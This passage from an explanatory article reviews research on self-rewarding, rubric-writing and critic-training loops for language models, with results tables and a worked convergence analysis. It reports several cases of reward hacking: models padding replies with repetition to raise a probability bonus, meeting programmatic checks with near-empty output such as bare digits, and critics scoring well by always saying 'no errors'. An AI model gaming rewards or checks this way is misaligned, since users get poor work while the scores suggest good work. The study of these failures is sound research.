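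Without the reward for length, the model wrote 4.5 criteria per task instead of 8.3 on EvalAgent, a set of open-ended tasks with criteria drawn from expert sources. Its score dropped from 50.1 to 45.6 per cent. The model had merged several requirements into a few vague ones, which gave it less information about what to fix, though the criteria had not become absurdly easy. Removing the reward made almost no difference on two benchmarks with explicit instructions, so testing only on those could easily have missed the drop.

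Yu and colleagues also tried training without the reference rubric. Rewarding only agreement with the model's own rubric gave an average of 57.2 per cent across three instruction-following benchmarks, slightly above the 56.8 from using only the reference rubric. The model had learned to follow its own rubrics, but the rubrics it wrote got worse. When another model used them to judge responses on RewardBench 2, its accuracy was 68.1 per cent, down from 71.7 before reinforcement learning. Training with the reference rubric raised it to 74.6. On the open-ended tasks, where a rubric needs to anticipate more, training with the model's own rubric scored 43.0 per cent and training with the reference rubric scored 47.8.

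Rewarding a model for text to which it assigns high probability fails in a different way. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on requests with extra conditions that a program could check, such as a certain number of words. The program couldn't check whether the response answered the request. To protect quality, they added a bonus based on the probability that a frozen copy of the model from before training assigned to the response, given the request alone. GPT-5.6 Sol rated the quality of the responses from 1 to 10.

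| Reward | Conditions met (%) | Quality | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Conditions only | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
| Conditions plus probability bonus | 36.8 | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| Conditions plus limited bonus | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 |

Quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91 with the probability bonus, but most of that fall also occurred without it. Without the bonus, the model met the conditions with short replies that said little. The bonus led it to pad its replies with repetition, because a phrase becomes very predictable once it has appeared several times. The share of two-token sequences that were unique fell from 71 to 18 per cent. The bonus had this effect even though it could never exceed 0.1, a tenth of the reward for meeting every condition.

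A likelihood-ratio score would probably reward repetition less, because a repeated phrase is highly probable under both opposed instructions.

Yoon and colleagues fixed the bonus by setting limits on it. Before training, the model writes one response with the extra conditions and one without them. The researchers measure the average log-probability per token of both, given the request alone. A new response gets the bonus only if its own average falls between the two. A response below that range keeps the reward for meeting conditions, while one above it gets no reward at all, so repetition no longer raises the reward. This preserved quality but lost about two thirds of the improvement in meeting conditions.

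They also tried a self-judge, which gave a bonus to responses that the original model graded above its own average. On Tülu 3 8B, the quality rating was 4.64 with the self-judge, 5.43 with a stronger judge and 5.23 with the limited probability bonus. On Qwen3-4B with reasoning, the self-judge nearly matched the stronger judge, at 5.23 to 5.32, and the limited bonus gave 4.95. A self-judge can therefore provide a useful reward, though how it compares with the alternatives depends on the model.

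The results for conditions alone also show that automatic checks on checkable tasks can reward poor responses. In one of the study's examples, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in an explanation and replied with little more than the digits 0 to 4. The program gave it full credit. A critic trained on such results would learn that this was a good response, so keeping a critic accurate on checkable tasks helps only if the checks measure what users want.

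Errors shared by the writer and the judge are harder to fix with a better formula. When a model firmly believes something false and gives a high grade to an answer that states it, training makes that answer more probable, and the next version is even more confident in it. A model's preference for its own answers can make this worse when they compete with those of other models.

### When the loop settles, and on what

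An idealised version of the loop shows what convergence would mean. Assume that the judge never changes, that each round finds the exact optimum, and that every possible answer starts with some probability. Each round maximises the judge's reward minus β times a standard measure of distance from the previous model, the KL divergence. The new probability of an answer y is then proportional to

p(y) · exp(reward(y) / β)

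For two answers, each round therefore adds (reward of the first − reward of the second) / β to the log-odds of the first. Suppose the right answer starts with a probability of 0.2 and the wrong one with 0.8, the judge gives them rewards of 0.6 and 0.4, and β is 0.2. The log-odds of the right answer start at −1.39 and rise by 1 each round, so after three rounds its probability is 0.83. The low starting probability hardly matters, because it lowers the log-odds by a fixed amount and every round raises them.

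Suppose the judge prefers the wrong answer by the same amount, and the right answer starts with a probability of 0.8. After three rounds, that probability falls to 0.17. The loop converges equally well in both cases, to whichever answer the judge prefers, so a proof of convergence is reassuring only if it also assumes that the judge's preferences are right.

If the reward is the model's own log-probability, the model's initial probabilities determine which answer it comes to favor. Each round multiplies the log-odds by 1 + 1/β. With β equal to 1, an answer that starts at a probability of 0.6 reaches 0.96 after three rounds, and one that starts at 0.4 falls to 0.04. This makes the model more consistent, but it improves accuracy only on questions where the right answer was already the most probable one and reduces it on the others.

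All three assumptions fail in real training. A refreshed critic changes from round to round, updates are approximate, and the model can't learn from a rare correct answer that it may never sample. An outside check changes the result more reliably than further rounds do. AudioRSI gives a point for a correct answer, so however wrong the critic is, it can't make a wrong answer score higher than a right one with the same format.

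### Rewarding a critique for the revision it produces

The same methods can train the critic. The program gives each critique to a reviser and scores it by the share of revised answers that are correct, rather than by how convincing it sounds. Suppose six of eight revisions are correct after one critique of a wrong answer, and only two of eight after another. The critiques get rewards of 0.75 and 0.25, and the critic learns to write critiques more like the first.

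As with RealCritic's scores, the reviser's own skill affects the result. If the reviser gets five of eight right without a critique, the first critique added only one correct revision and the second led to three fewer. This matters less for training than for a benchmark, because both critiques are scored using the same reviser, and comparing each reward with the average removes the shared effect of its skill. But if the reviser ignores critiques, they all have the same expected reward, so the critic learns only from noise.

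A critic can also score well without finding any mistakes if most first answers are already right. If 90 per cent are correct, a critic that always reports "no errors" leaves them unchanged and receives an average reward of at least 0.9. Critique-RL should be less prone to this problem, since it first trains the critic to judge whether answers are correct. Balancing the training data between right and wrong answers would also lower the reward for always reporting "no errors".

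This kind of reward works best when a program can check the revised answer. For an essay or a letter, a judge has to decide whether the revision is better. If the same model is both critic and judge, it can earn reward by suggesting changes that it rates highly, such as more detail, whether or not they help the reader.
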